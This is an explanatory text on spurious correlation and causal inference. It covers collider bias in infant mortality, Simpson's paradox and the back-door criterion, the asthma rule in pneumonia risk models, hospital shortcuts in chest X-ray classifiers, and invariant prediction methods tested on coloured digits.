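Smoking harms every kind of baby in this example, but it also adds 7,000 babies who have no defect, and who rarely die, to the group of small babies. As a result, only 1 in 13 of smokers' small babies has a defect, compared with 1 in 6 of nonsmokers'. This smaller share of defects lowers the death rate among smokers' small babies by more than the harm from smoking raises it. If the records included defects, an analyst could hold both defects and birth weight fixed, and the ratio of smokers' to nonsmokers' death rates would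 return to 1.5.

The correlation among small babies is still useful for prediction. A doctor who knew only a baby's weight and whether the mother smoked should worry more about a small baby if the mother did not smoke. But the correlation is not a reason to smoke during pregnancy. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, stress that estimates biased in this way do not describe a causal relationship in any population, including the one the data came from.

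### Rival explanations

The birth records alone can't rule out the simplest rival explanation, that smoking really does benefit small babies. But the same reversal appears in many comparisons that don't involve tobacco. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* lists comparisons of twins with single babies, older with younger mothers, and women with and without high blood pressure. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* describes a similar puzzle for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which seems to protect babies once analysts separate out the harm it does through early birth. It would be strange if all these risks benefited small or early babies, so a general explanation seems more likely.

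Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith object to the collider explanation in *The tale wagged by the DAG* (a DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is the usual form of causal graph). They prefer a biological account in which some babies are small because of random accidents early in development that do much more damage than smoking. Daniel and colleagues reply that this is almost the same explanation, because such accidents are the kind of unrecorded cause that the graph includes. Krieger and Davey Smith also point out that drawing a possible bias doesn't show that it exists or is large enough to explain the figures. Daniel and colleagues agree, and say that this is why researchers went on to calculate whether plausible defects could produce those figures. De Stavola and colleagues report that reasonable values are enough to do so. This makes the collider explanation credible, though it doesn't prove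 that defects are the cause.

Another explanation concerns the denominator of the death rate. Studies that group babies by length of pregnancy usually divide the deaths among babies born in a given week by the number born that week. The "fetuses-at-risk" approach divides them by the number of pregnancies still continuing. Suppose that 10,000 smokers and 10,000 non-smokers are still pregnant at 30 weeks. If 100 of the smokers give birth that week and 10 of the babies die, the smokers' death rate per birth is 10 per cent. If 40 of the non-smokers give birth and 6 of the babies die, their rate is 15 per cent. But the smokers' rate per continuing pregnancy is higher, at 1.0 per thousand against 0.6.

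*Towards a unified perinatal theory* attributes the crossing of the death rates mainly to timing. Births in high-risk groups start to increase earlier in pregnancy, so more of their early babies are reasonably healthy. This seems compatible with the collider explanation, since smokers' small babies in the table also include more healthy ones. Counting all continuing pregnancies removes the reversal because it doesn't select babies by when they were born.

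De Stavola and colleagues try to estimate the missing variable, which they suggest may be growth in the womb, of which birth weight is only a crude measure. Their method builds on a model by Allen Wilcox, in which newborns come from two hidden populations, a large one of mostly full-term babies and a smaller one that includes many of the lightest. An estimate of which population a baby belongs to can then stand in for growth. But poverty may slow growth, so simply holding growth fixed would hide part of poverty's harm.

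### The same numbers for patients and plants

Holding weight fixed gives the wrong answer in the birth records, but in other cases the separate groups give the right answer and the overall figures mislead. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, show that the same numbers can occur in either kind of case. They imagine 80 patients, half of whom receive a treatment.

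| Patients | Recovered, treated | Recovered, untreated |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The treatment seems to help patients overall but to harm both men and women. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who discussed a related example in 1951. It arises here because men recover more often than women with or without the treatment, and men make up three quarters of the treated patients but only one quarter of the untreated. Lindley and Novick suggest that the doctor may have distrusted the treatment and been reluctant to give it to women, who were already less likely to recover.

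If both sexes do worse with the treatment, it makes no sense to give it to a patient just because the doctor doesn't know the patient's sex. The doctor should therefore use the separate figures for men and women.

Lindley and Novick then apply the same numbers to plants. White and black varieties replace treated and untreated patients, high yield replaces recovery, and tall and short plants replace men and women. The white variety does better overall but worse among both tall and short plants. A farmer should still plant the white variety, because it makes plants more likely to grow tall and tall plants yield more. Three quarters of the white plants grow tall, compared with a quarter of the black ones. Comparing only plants of the same height leaves out this advantage.

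Lindley and Novick noted that Simon would call the correlation spurious for the patients and real for the plants. They avoided the language of causation themselves because they thought nobody had defined it well enough, and relied instead on exchangeability, a judgement that one's probabilities would stay the same if the individuals swapped places. For example, a doctor may judge a new male patient exchangeable with earlier men who had the same treatment. This gives the right answers, but the doctor still has to decide which individuals are exchangeable, and Lindley and Novick recommended causality as a guide. Pearl (2013) argues in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that they lacked a way to write down the crucial fact that treatment doesn't change a patient's sex.

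### The back-door criterion

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gives a rule for choosing which variables to hold fixed. A set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if:

- X does not affect any variable in Z, either directly or through other variables.
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

Paths of the second kind enter X "through the back door", and they carry correlation that doesn't come from X's own effects. If Z satisfies both conditions, then

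P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z),

where the sum runs over all values z of Z. The formula weights each group by its share of the whole population, P(z), whereas the overall recovery rate weights it by its share among those who had treatment x, P(z | x).

For the patients, the graph has arrows from sex to treatment, from sex to recovery and from treatment to recovery. The only back-door path is treatment ← sex → recovery. Sex blocks it, and treatment doesn't affect sex, so the analyst should adjust for sex. Half the patients are men, so the formula gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 per cent if everyone receives the treatment, and 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50 per cent if nobody does. The treatment lowers the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, provided nothing else influences both who receives it and who recovers.

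For the plants, an arrow runs from variety to height instead, so height fails the first condition. If the farmer assigned the seeds without regard to soil or anything else that affects yield, no arrow points into variety, so there is no back-door path to block. The overall figures of 50 and 40 per cent are then correct. Adjusting for height would give 40 and 50 per cent, which would be right only if half the plants grew tall whichever variety the farmer sowed.

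Birth weight fails the first condition too, because smoking affects it. An analyst who wants the total effect of smoking on infant death should adjust for poverty, if poverty influences both, but not for birth weight. The graphs for the patients and the plants are Markov equivalent, so the analyst could not use any test on the 80 cases to determine which one applies.

Knowing the order of events isn't enough to decide what to adjust for. A simpler rule would be to adjust for whatever happened before the treatment and nothing that happened after it. Christensen, a statistician, offers something close to this when he argues that people can base a choice only on what they have observed by the time they must make it. A farmer can't wait to see how tall a plant grows and then change the seed. But the barren proxy from the previous section may be settled before the treatment, and adjusting for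 it still creates a bias. Adjusting for more variables isn't always safer either. Pearl describes a graph in which adjusting for five variables, one after another, can reverse the result at every step, with the correct answer alternating between the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

The right adjustment also depends on which effect the analyst wants to know. *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, by Dong, Cai and Zhao, discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted about 44 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, yet most departments showed no significant bias against women. If women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, then department is a mediator, and the university-wide figures, without adjustment for department, measure the total effect of sex on admission. Someone who wants to know whether admissions committees treated men and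 women differently needs the direct effect, and must hold department fixed. But if a hidden factor influenced both the choice of department and admission, department would also be a collider, and comparing applicants within departments could mislead in the same way as comparing babies of the same weight.

### Reversals without confounding

Pearl considers Simpson's paradox resolved. Dong and colleagues disagree, because they think his account attributes every case to confounding. They use "confounding" broadly, to include adjusting for a collider or failing to adjust for a mediator when estimating a direct effect. They argue that some reversals have other sources even under this broad usage.

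Dong and colleagues use an example from earlier critics of Pearl that involves no causal question. Two bags contain big and small marbles. Big marbles are red more often than small ones in each bag (90 against 80 per cent in one, 33 against 10 in the other), but less often in the two bags combined (56 against 70 per cent). Pearl distinguishes the numerical reversal from the paradox, which arises only when the reversal seems causally impossible. A defender could say that the marbles show only a numerical reversal. Dong and colleagues find it somewhat ad hoc to build causation into the definition of the paradox, but they don't think the example weakens Pearl's account much. If size had no connection with bag, chance would produce such an uneven split of sizes between the bags less than once in a million times. If someone had sorted the marbles by size and colour, the bag would be a collider.

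They put more weight on cases that do raise a causal question. Suppose selfish animals average 4 offspring and altruistic ones 3 in group A, while in group B they average 2 and 1. Group A has 200 selfish and 800 altruistic members, and group B has 800 selfish and 200 altruistic. Overall, altruists then average 2.6 offspring and selfish animals only 2.4, even though selfish animals have more offspring within each group. The uneven split could be due to chance in which few animals founded each group, in which case no common cause, collider or mediator explains it.

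Pearl's explanation of why reversals surprise us still applies here. It rests on a theorem that an action which makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must also make it more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. Pearl states that this holds whether or not the third variable is a confounder. The back-door formula also works. It weights the groups equally, so selfish animals average 3 offspring and altruists 2. The example does refute Pearl's claim that a graph with this shape cannot produce a reversal, if he means the claim to cover finite samples as well as the underlying probabilities.

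Another reply uses the plant example, in which variety and yield have no common cause. The overall comparison correctly measures the total effect, yet the figures still reverse when the analyst holds height fixed. Pearl uses a medical version of the same example, with blood pressure in place of height, so his account already includes a reversal without confounding in the usual, narrower sense.

The total cholesterol example is harder to answer. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which Dong and colleagues treat as protective. In their invented data, half of the patients develop heart disease whether their total is high or low. But patients with a high total develop it more often both among those with low HDL (61.5 against 57.1 per cent) and among those with high HDL (44.4 against 40 per cent). HDL is part of the total by definition, so it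 is neither a common cause of total cholesterol and heart disease nor an effect of total cholesterol.

A defender can reply that "the effect of total cholesterol" has no single meaning, because raising it through LDL and raising it through HDL would have different results. Dong and colleagues agree that the analyst should use LDL and HDL separately. But the back-door criterion takes the variables as given, so it can't show that one of them was a bad choice.

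Dong and colleagues' last example resembles Yule's marriages and deaths. Each year for six years, someone measures the heights of 20 American children and the mathematical knowledge of 20 Chinese children, and pairs the children in a fixed order. Within any one year, height and knowledge are unrelated, but over all six years they correlate strongly because both groups are growing up. Like Yule, Dong and colleagues attribute the correlation to the dependence of each year's figures on the previous year's, not to time itself. They solve this by giving each year its own pair of variables, which produces two parallel chains with no arrows between them. The result is still a causal graph, but the analyst needs to know how children grow and learn before choosing its variables.

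## Asthma and pneumonia: a real correlation that is wrong for the decision

Many people who build predictors want accurate forecasts and have no interest in causal effects. But someone usually acts on a forecast, and the action may change what made it accurate. A 1990s project on pneumonia, which then caused over 900,000 hospital admissions a year in the United States, ran into this problem with asthma.

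### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers hoped to identify as many patients as possible who could safely recover at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. Their data came from 78 American hospitals and covered 14,199 adult inpatients, about 11 per cent of whom died. Each record listed 46 findings, such as the patient's age, blood pressure and whether they had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. All eight did well. Of the roughly 30 per cent of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5 per cent died.

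One of the methods produced readable rules, such as that patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood are at low risk (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*), the method also learned from one of the project's data sets that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This rule doesn't appear in the two papers from the 1990s. But Caruana had worked on the project, and he and his colleagues report in the 2015 paper that a new model trained on the same 14,199 patients learned the same pattern.

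Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their risk fell below average. If doctors had followed the rule that asthma lowers risk and sent these patients home, they would have taken away the care that had lowered it.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5. The team still decided not to use the networks on patients. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't see what other patterns like it the networks had learned. Logistic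 regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the team could correct that by changing one weight.

The 2015 model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus ten terms for pairs of features, and a doctor can inspect and redraw each one. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Besides asthma, it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. These curves stand out because they contradict medical knowledge, but an effect of care is harder to notice when it matches what doctors expect. For example, the predicted risk jumps at about age 86, and one explanation they offer is that doctors treat patients over 85 differently.

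### Two different risks

In Caruana's explanation, asthma directly raises a pneumonia patient's risk of death, but also gets the patient into intensive care, where the extra care lowers it. Both effects are causal. If a clerk entered asthma on the wrong patient's chart, that patient would probably go to intensive care and be more likely to survive. So we can't reject the feature as spurious if "spurious" means "non-causal". The correlation may also be stable, since it should appear in any hospital that treats asthma patients this way, so training on data from several hospitals, or testing on a new one, might not reveal any problem.

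The problem is that the model answers a different question from the one the doctor is asking. Let X be the findings at admission, C the care a patient receives and D death. A model trained on the records estimates

P(D | X = x) = Σ P(D | X = x, C = c) P(C = c | X = x),

where the sum runs over the kinds of care c. The last factor describes how doctors assign care at present. A doctor who is considering sending a patient home needs to know instead

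P(D | X = x, do(C = home)).

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that whether a patient goes to intensive care or an ordinary ward depends only on the patient's group and on chance, so that differences in death rates within a group measure the effect of the care.

| Patients | Share sent to intensive care | Risk in intensive care | Risk on a ward | Risk at home | Forecast under present care |
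|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 6% |
| History of chest pain | 50% | 4% | 14% | 22% | 9% |
| Neither | 10% | 2% | 12% | 16% | 11% |

The forecast ranks the groups in exactly the opposite order to their risk of death at home. Asthma patients have the lowest predicted risk, although they always do worst when all groups get the same care. With 1,000 patients in each group, 260 die in total under present care. Sending the asthma patients home because their predicted risk is lowest would raise the total to 500, while sending home the patients with neither condition would raise it to 310.

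Even knowing a patient's risk at home isn't quite enough to decide whether to admit them, because the decision depends on how much a hospital would reduce that risk. A patient in the last days of cancer may be at very high risk anywhere and gain little from admission.

The forecast is the right quantity for other purposes. A company originally collected the pneumonia records to compare hospitals' death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were. That comparison requires the number of deaths expected under typical care, which should be lower for a hospital with many asthma patients. If such a hospital has more deaths than expected because it kept those patients out of intensive care, the comparison should count the extra deaths against it.

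Acting on the forecast would also change later forecasts. In this example, 30 per cent of asthma patients would die if hospitals began sending them home, and a model retrained on the new records would rate asthma as the most dangerous of the three. Doctors would admit these patients again, their death rate would fall, and the next model could rate asthma as low risk again.

### Why the records could not give the risk at home

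Cooper and colleagues recognized that their records covered only hospital patients and so could not be used to estimate the risk of death at home. A correct causal graph would not have helped. They therefore explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. This assumption probably fails for the asthma patients. Ambrosino and colleagues likewise warned that their rules actually predicted death among inpatients.

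A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would answer the question, but Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical because some severely ill people would have to stay at home. They suggested randomising doctors instead, so that only some had access to the model's advice.

The records don't establish Caruana's explanation either. Suppose doctors admitted asthma patients even with mild pneumonia, but admitted other people only when they were seriously ill. Admission would then be a collider, asthma → admission ← severity → death, like low birth weight in the previous section. Asthma patients in hospital would be less ill on average than the other patients, and would die less often even if intensive care did nothing for them. The recorded findings capture some of this difference in severity, but perhaps not all. Caruana and colleagues don't report death rates with and without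 intensive care, which might have helped to distinguish the two explanations. Sending asthma patients home would be a mistake under either explanation, since the selection effect would arise only among admitted patients, not among everyone who arrives with pneumonia.

A follow-up study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), used 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, including some treated at home. It also replaced death as the outcome with a wider category of "dire outcomes", which included severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure. The stated reason was that admission decisions depend on more than the risk of death. The change also helps with the asthma problem, because a patient whom intensive care saved from respiratory failure now counts as having had a dire outcome.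 It doesn't solve the problem entirely, because doctors had presumably sent the healthier patients home. Anyone comparing the two settings would need to adjust for whatever affected both that choice and survival.

If researchers remove asthma from the data before training, related features such as wheezing can partly take its place. Deleting the asthma curve from a finished additive model avoids this, but asthma then has no effect on the predicted risk. A doctor can redraw the curve to show a higher risk, but must get the size of the increase from a source other than these records.

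### Reading the hospital from an X-ray

In a contrasting case, the feature has no causal path to the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The reports for 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images indicated pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. The researchers trained neural networks on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on images from other patients. The table gives the AUCs.

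| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network that scored 0.931 did no better within either hospital than a network trained only on that hospital's images. Most of the improvement comes from comparing patients from different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91 per cent of the two hospitals' pneumonia images and 20 per cent of their images without pneumonia, so a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861.

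Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95 per cent of NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital's identity, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

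Retellings sometimes merge the two networks. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026), a survey of how researchers use the term, describes the pneumonia detector as having learned the token. The evidence that pneumonia detectors use which hospital an image came from is from a different experiment. Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent but varying the rate at each hospital. With 5 per cent at each, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the rates gave 0.849 on the two hospitals and 0.683 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard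 to explain unless the networks were using the hospital.

### When the hospital is a legitimate clue

The graph here is a fork: marks on the image ← hospital → pneumonia. Moving the token would not affect anyone's lungs. But a doctor may reasonably use the fact that pneumonia is common in a particular hospital, because the probability of a label given a sign depends on how common the label is, as with the crooked stroke in handwritten 7s. If a certain shadow is ten times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in those without, a patient with this shadow has an 84 per cent chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai's rate, but only 11 per cent at the NIH's. A system that ignored the hospital would give the wrong probability for at least one of the two.

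Using the hospital as a feature therefore seems legitimate if the system is used only in the hospitals it was trained on, their disease rates haven't changed, and the user wants an overall probability of disease. Even then, it would be safer to enter the local rate as an explicit input than to let the network infer it from a token, because someone can then update it. If the doctor wants a reading of the image alone, to combine with other knowledge of the patient, using the hospital would count the local rate twice.

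A hospital's pneumonia rate is also useful to a doctor only if it reflects actual disease. Many patients at Mount Sinai were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, which would make pneumonia more common there. But the software that labelled the hospital's images also counted a case as positive when the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. To the extent that the rate reflects this labelling, it doesn't help a doctor judge whether a patient has pneumonia.

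Restricting a system to one hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network identified without error whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department, which used scanners from different manufacturers. The pneumonia rate was 41.1 per cent on the wards and 32.8 per cent in the emergency department.

Some clues predict a diagnosis in every hospital but don't help doctors make it. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. A model that relies on drains could be good at finding past cases in an archive, but it would miss patients who arrive at the emergency department untreated. Zech and colleagues warn that such models "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility". The asthma rule has the same weakness because it also depends on care that a new patient has not yet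 received.

### Shortcuts in current medical imaging

Researchers call clues of this kind shortcuts, and they soon found more. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, for example, models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Recent work suggests the problem persists, although its size is uncertain.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. Its AUC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without them. They cite an older network with a much larger gap, 0.940 against 0.770. The smaller gap doesn't prove that MedCLIP relies less on drains, because noticing a drain can't help to rank images that all contain one. Pedersen and colleagues also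 found other signs of shortcuts in how the model's confidence changed from layer to layer. They urge caution about the data because three of the five images they checked by eye showed a drain missing from the labels.

Editing an image gives more direct evidence, as it did with the horizontal and vertical bars. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that alters real chest X-rays to test diagnostic models. The results indicate that leading models trained to predict several conditions at once may use shortcuts, and the paper suggests that one shortcut is treating one condition as evidence of another.

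Studies of what models encode are less conclusive. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, compared which images 18 public models represent as similar. On chest X-rays, agreement between models depended more on the image's source and viewing angle than on the medical findings. But as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, recovering the hospital from a model's internal features doesn't show that its diagnoses rely on that information.

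The same review warns that forcing a model to ignore the hospital can remove useful information, because hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are. In one of its examples, researchers filtered the features of a model for tissue slides, and the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The filter could have lowered the disease AUC by removing a shortcut or by removing real medical information, and we can't tell which from these figures alone. For chest X-rays, *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that pretraining on unlabelled images from several sites raised the AUC at an unseen site by about 0.095. Suppressing information about the site did not reliably raise it further.

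Some specialties still do not routinely test models on unseen equipment. According to *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026), no earlier study on grading liver scarring had held out each scanner in turn, or measured how much scanner information a model's features retain. Such tests can expose a model that recognises scanners, but they could miss one that relies on chest drains.

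## Coloured digits: using several environments in place of causal knowledge

The networks that recognised hospitals did worse in Indiana because the link between a hospital's X-rays and its pneumonia rate doesn't hold at other hospitals. This suggests a way to find spurious correlations without drawing a causal graph. An analyst could collect data from several environments, such as hospitals, countries or years, in which some mechanisms differ, and keep only the correlations that stay the same in all of them. The hope is that these are causal, because the way a cause produces its effect should not depend on how common the cause is.

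### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this hope into a statistical test. Suppose an analyst wants to know which features directly cause Y. If a set S contains all of Y's direct causes, then Y should depend on S in the same way in every environment, provided the environments don't differ in how Y responds to its causes. For each possible set S, the method tests the hypothesis that

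Y = μ + γ·X_S + ε,

where X_S stands for the features in S. The constant μ, the coefficients γ and the distribution of the error ε must be the same in every environment, and ε must be independent of X_S. In practice the analyst regresses Y on the features in S and checks whether the coefficients or the spread of the errors differ between environments. The method then reports only the features that belong to every set that passes.

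A small example shows why it takes this last step. Suppose X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise. Both noise terms have variance 1, while X₁ has variance 1 in environment A and 4 in environment B.

| Features in S | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Error variance in A | Error variance in B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 | No |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
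| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Using both features gives the most accurate forecasts, and the forecasts are equally good in A and B, even though X₂ is an effect of Y. A stable correlation therefore doesn't have to be causal. X₁ is the only feature in both of the sets that pass, so the method correctly reports X₁ alone. A third environment with noisier measurements of X₂ would also rule out the pair. For example, if the noise in X₂ had a variance of 4, the coefficients would change to 0.8 and 0.2.

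If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5 per cent of the time, then with probability at least 95 per cent every feature the method reports is a direct cause. This holds because the true set of causes passes its own test with at least that probability, and when it does, any feature that belongs to every passing set must also belong to the true set. Unlike the discovery methods that look for colliders, this one doesn't assume faithfulness, and the analyst doesn't have to know what differs between the environments.

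The guarantee covers false claims, but the method can still miss causes. If A and B differed only in the noise in X₂, Y would have the same distribution in both, so the empty set would pass and the method would report no causes. The same happens with a single environment. In one of Peters and colleagues' examples from real data, the activity of a yeast gene varied more when experimenters had disabled other genes, but this difference was no longer significant after accounting for a second gene's activity. The second gene is therefore the only cause the method could report from this test, and it reports nothing if some set without that gene also passes.

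The guarantee also depends on the causal assumptions that no environment changes how Y responds to its causes and that, with some exceptions, no hidden variable influences both Y and the features. Peters and colleagues show that an analyst with only one data set can create environments by splitting it on a variable that Y does not affect, such as something that happened earlier. In the example above, splitting the records into high and low values of X₂ would make even the regression on X₁ differ between the two halves. Choosing a valid split therefore requires already knowing something about what Y affects.

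### Invariant risk minimization

Testing every set of features is impractical for images. Even 20 features give more than a million sets, and a single pixel is rarely a plausible cause of anything. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that learns its own features. They call a correlation spurious "when we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it did in the past. If 80 per cent of the cows photographed in one country stand in green pastures, and 90 per cent in another, the difference suggests that a program should not identify cows by the grass. They object to the usual shuffling of all the data together because it destroys this information.

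Invariant risk minimization (IRM) divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which predicts the label from them. If Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment.

For the usual measures of error, the condition means that images with the same representation must have the same average label in every environment. This is less strict than invariant causal prediction, which also requires the errors to have the same distribution. A representation that discards everything can meet the condition, so the method must also minimise the error.

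This problem is hard to solve directly, because checking the condition means finding the best classifier for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

minimise Σ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ(dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1.

Here Φ produces the prediction, and w is a number that multiplies it. If scaling every prediction slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative there is not zero and the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

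Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), is the special case in which λ is zero.

### Red and green digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with probability 0.25, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75 per cent of the time. They then paired each label with a colour, red or green, and coloured the images so that colour matched the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and only 10 per cent in the test environment.

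In the two training environments combined, shape and colour indicate different labels for 32.5 per cent of images, and colour is right in about 65 per cent of those cases. The most accurate rule for the training images is therefore to follow colour every time, which gives the right label for 85 per cent of them but only 10 per cent of test images.

The penalty is meant to prevent this. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and a program that measures squared error predicts +c for one colour and −c for the other. The best c is 0.6 in an environment where colour is right 80 per cent of the time and 0.8 where it is right 90 per cent of the time, so only c = 0 avoids the penalty in both. For a program that uses shape, the best value is 0.5 in every environment.

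| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM greatly reduced the use of colour without anyone telling the program that colour was the problem. But simply removing the colour worked better.

### Why colour counts as spurious here

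The experimenters coloured each image according to its label, so the causal graph is shape → label → colour. Label and colour are correlated because the label causes the colour. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) point out that a correlation is not spurious in the causal sense if the label causes the feature, so they avoid the word "spurious".

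The data don't show that shape causes the label and colour is only an effect, so they give no causal reason to prefer shape. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes an equivalent way to produce the same data, in which the label comes first and then determines both shape and colour, each with some errors. This fork, shape ← label → colour, is Markov equivalent to the chain shape → label → colour. In the fork, shape and colour have the same causal role and differ only in their error rates. Shape's stays at 25 per cent, while colour's changes from one environment to the next.

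The experimenters chose which feature would vary between environments in how often it matched the label. If they had instead made colour match the label 75 per cent of the time in every environment, and shape 80, 90 and 10 per cent of the time, IRM would have been right to keep colour and discard shape. If colour had matched 90 per cent of the time in both training environments, IRM would have had no reason to discard it. Someone who wants a program to read digits would call colour spurious in all these cases, because colour is irrelevant to that purpose.

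Real environments are arguably more informative than the coloured digits, because nobody chooses which correlations will vary. People may also know that photographs from two countries differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, without being able to list those ways. This is the best reason to use a method such as IRM instead of deleting a known nuisance such as colour. But IRM still requires the causal assumption that the relevant features are related to the label in the same way in both countries. A similar assumption about two hospitals would fail if one hospital's software counted every mention of pneumonia as a case and the other's did not, because the relation between lungs and labels would then differ. A correlation such as the asthma rule could also hold in every environment and still be wrong for the decision.

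A direct cause can also be unstable. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) tests two versions of the coloured digits. In one, colour has no effect on the label once the digit is known to be odd or even. In the other, colour directly affects the label, but the size of the effect varies between environments. A method that discards every unstable feature would discard a real cause in the second version and lose useful information.

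Arjovsky and colleagues did not expect IRM to help with every task. In the dialogue that ends their paper, two students suggest that when people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label is often already stable, so ordinary training has a good chance of working. The students expect invariance to be more useful when the labels come from another source, for example when a program is trained to detect tumours in X-rays and the labels come from biopsies.

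### How many environments are enough

Even if the environments vary in the right ways, there may be too few of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues study a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of others, the nuisance features, varies between environments. They prove that when the input is a linear mixture of all these features, IRM finds the best predictor that ignores the nuisance features only if there are more environments than nuisance features. With fewer environments, IRM can achieve a lower training error by using the nuisance features.

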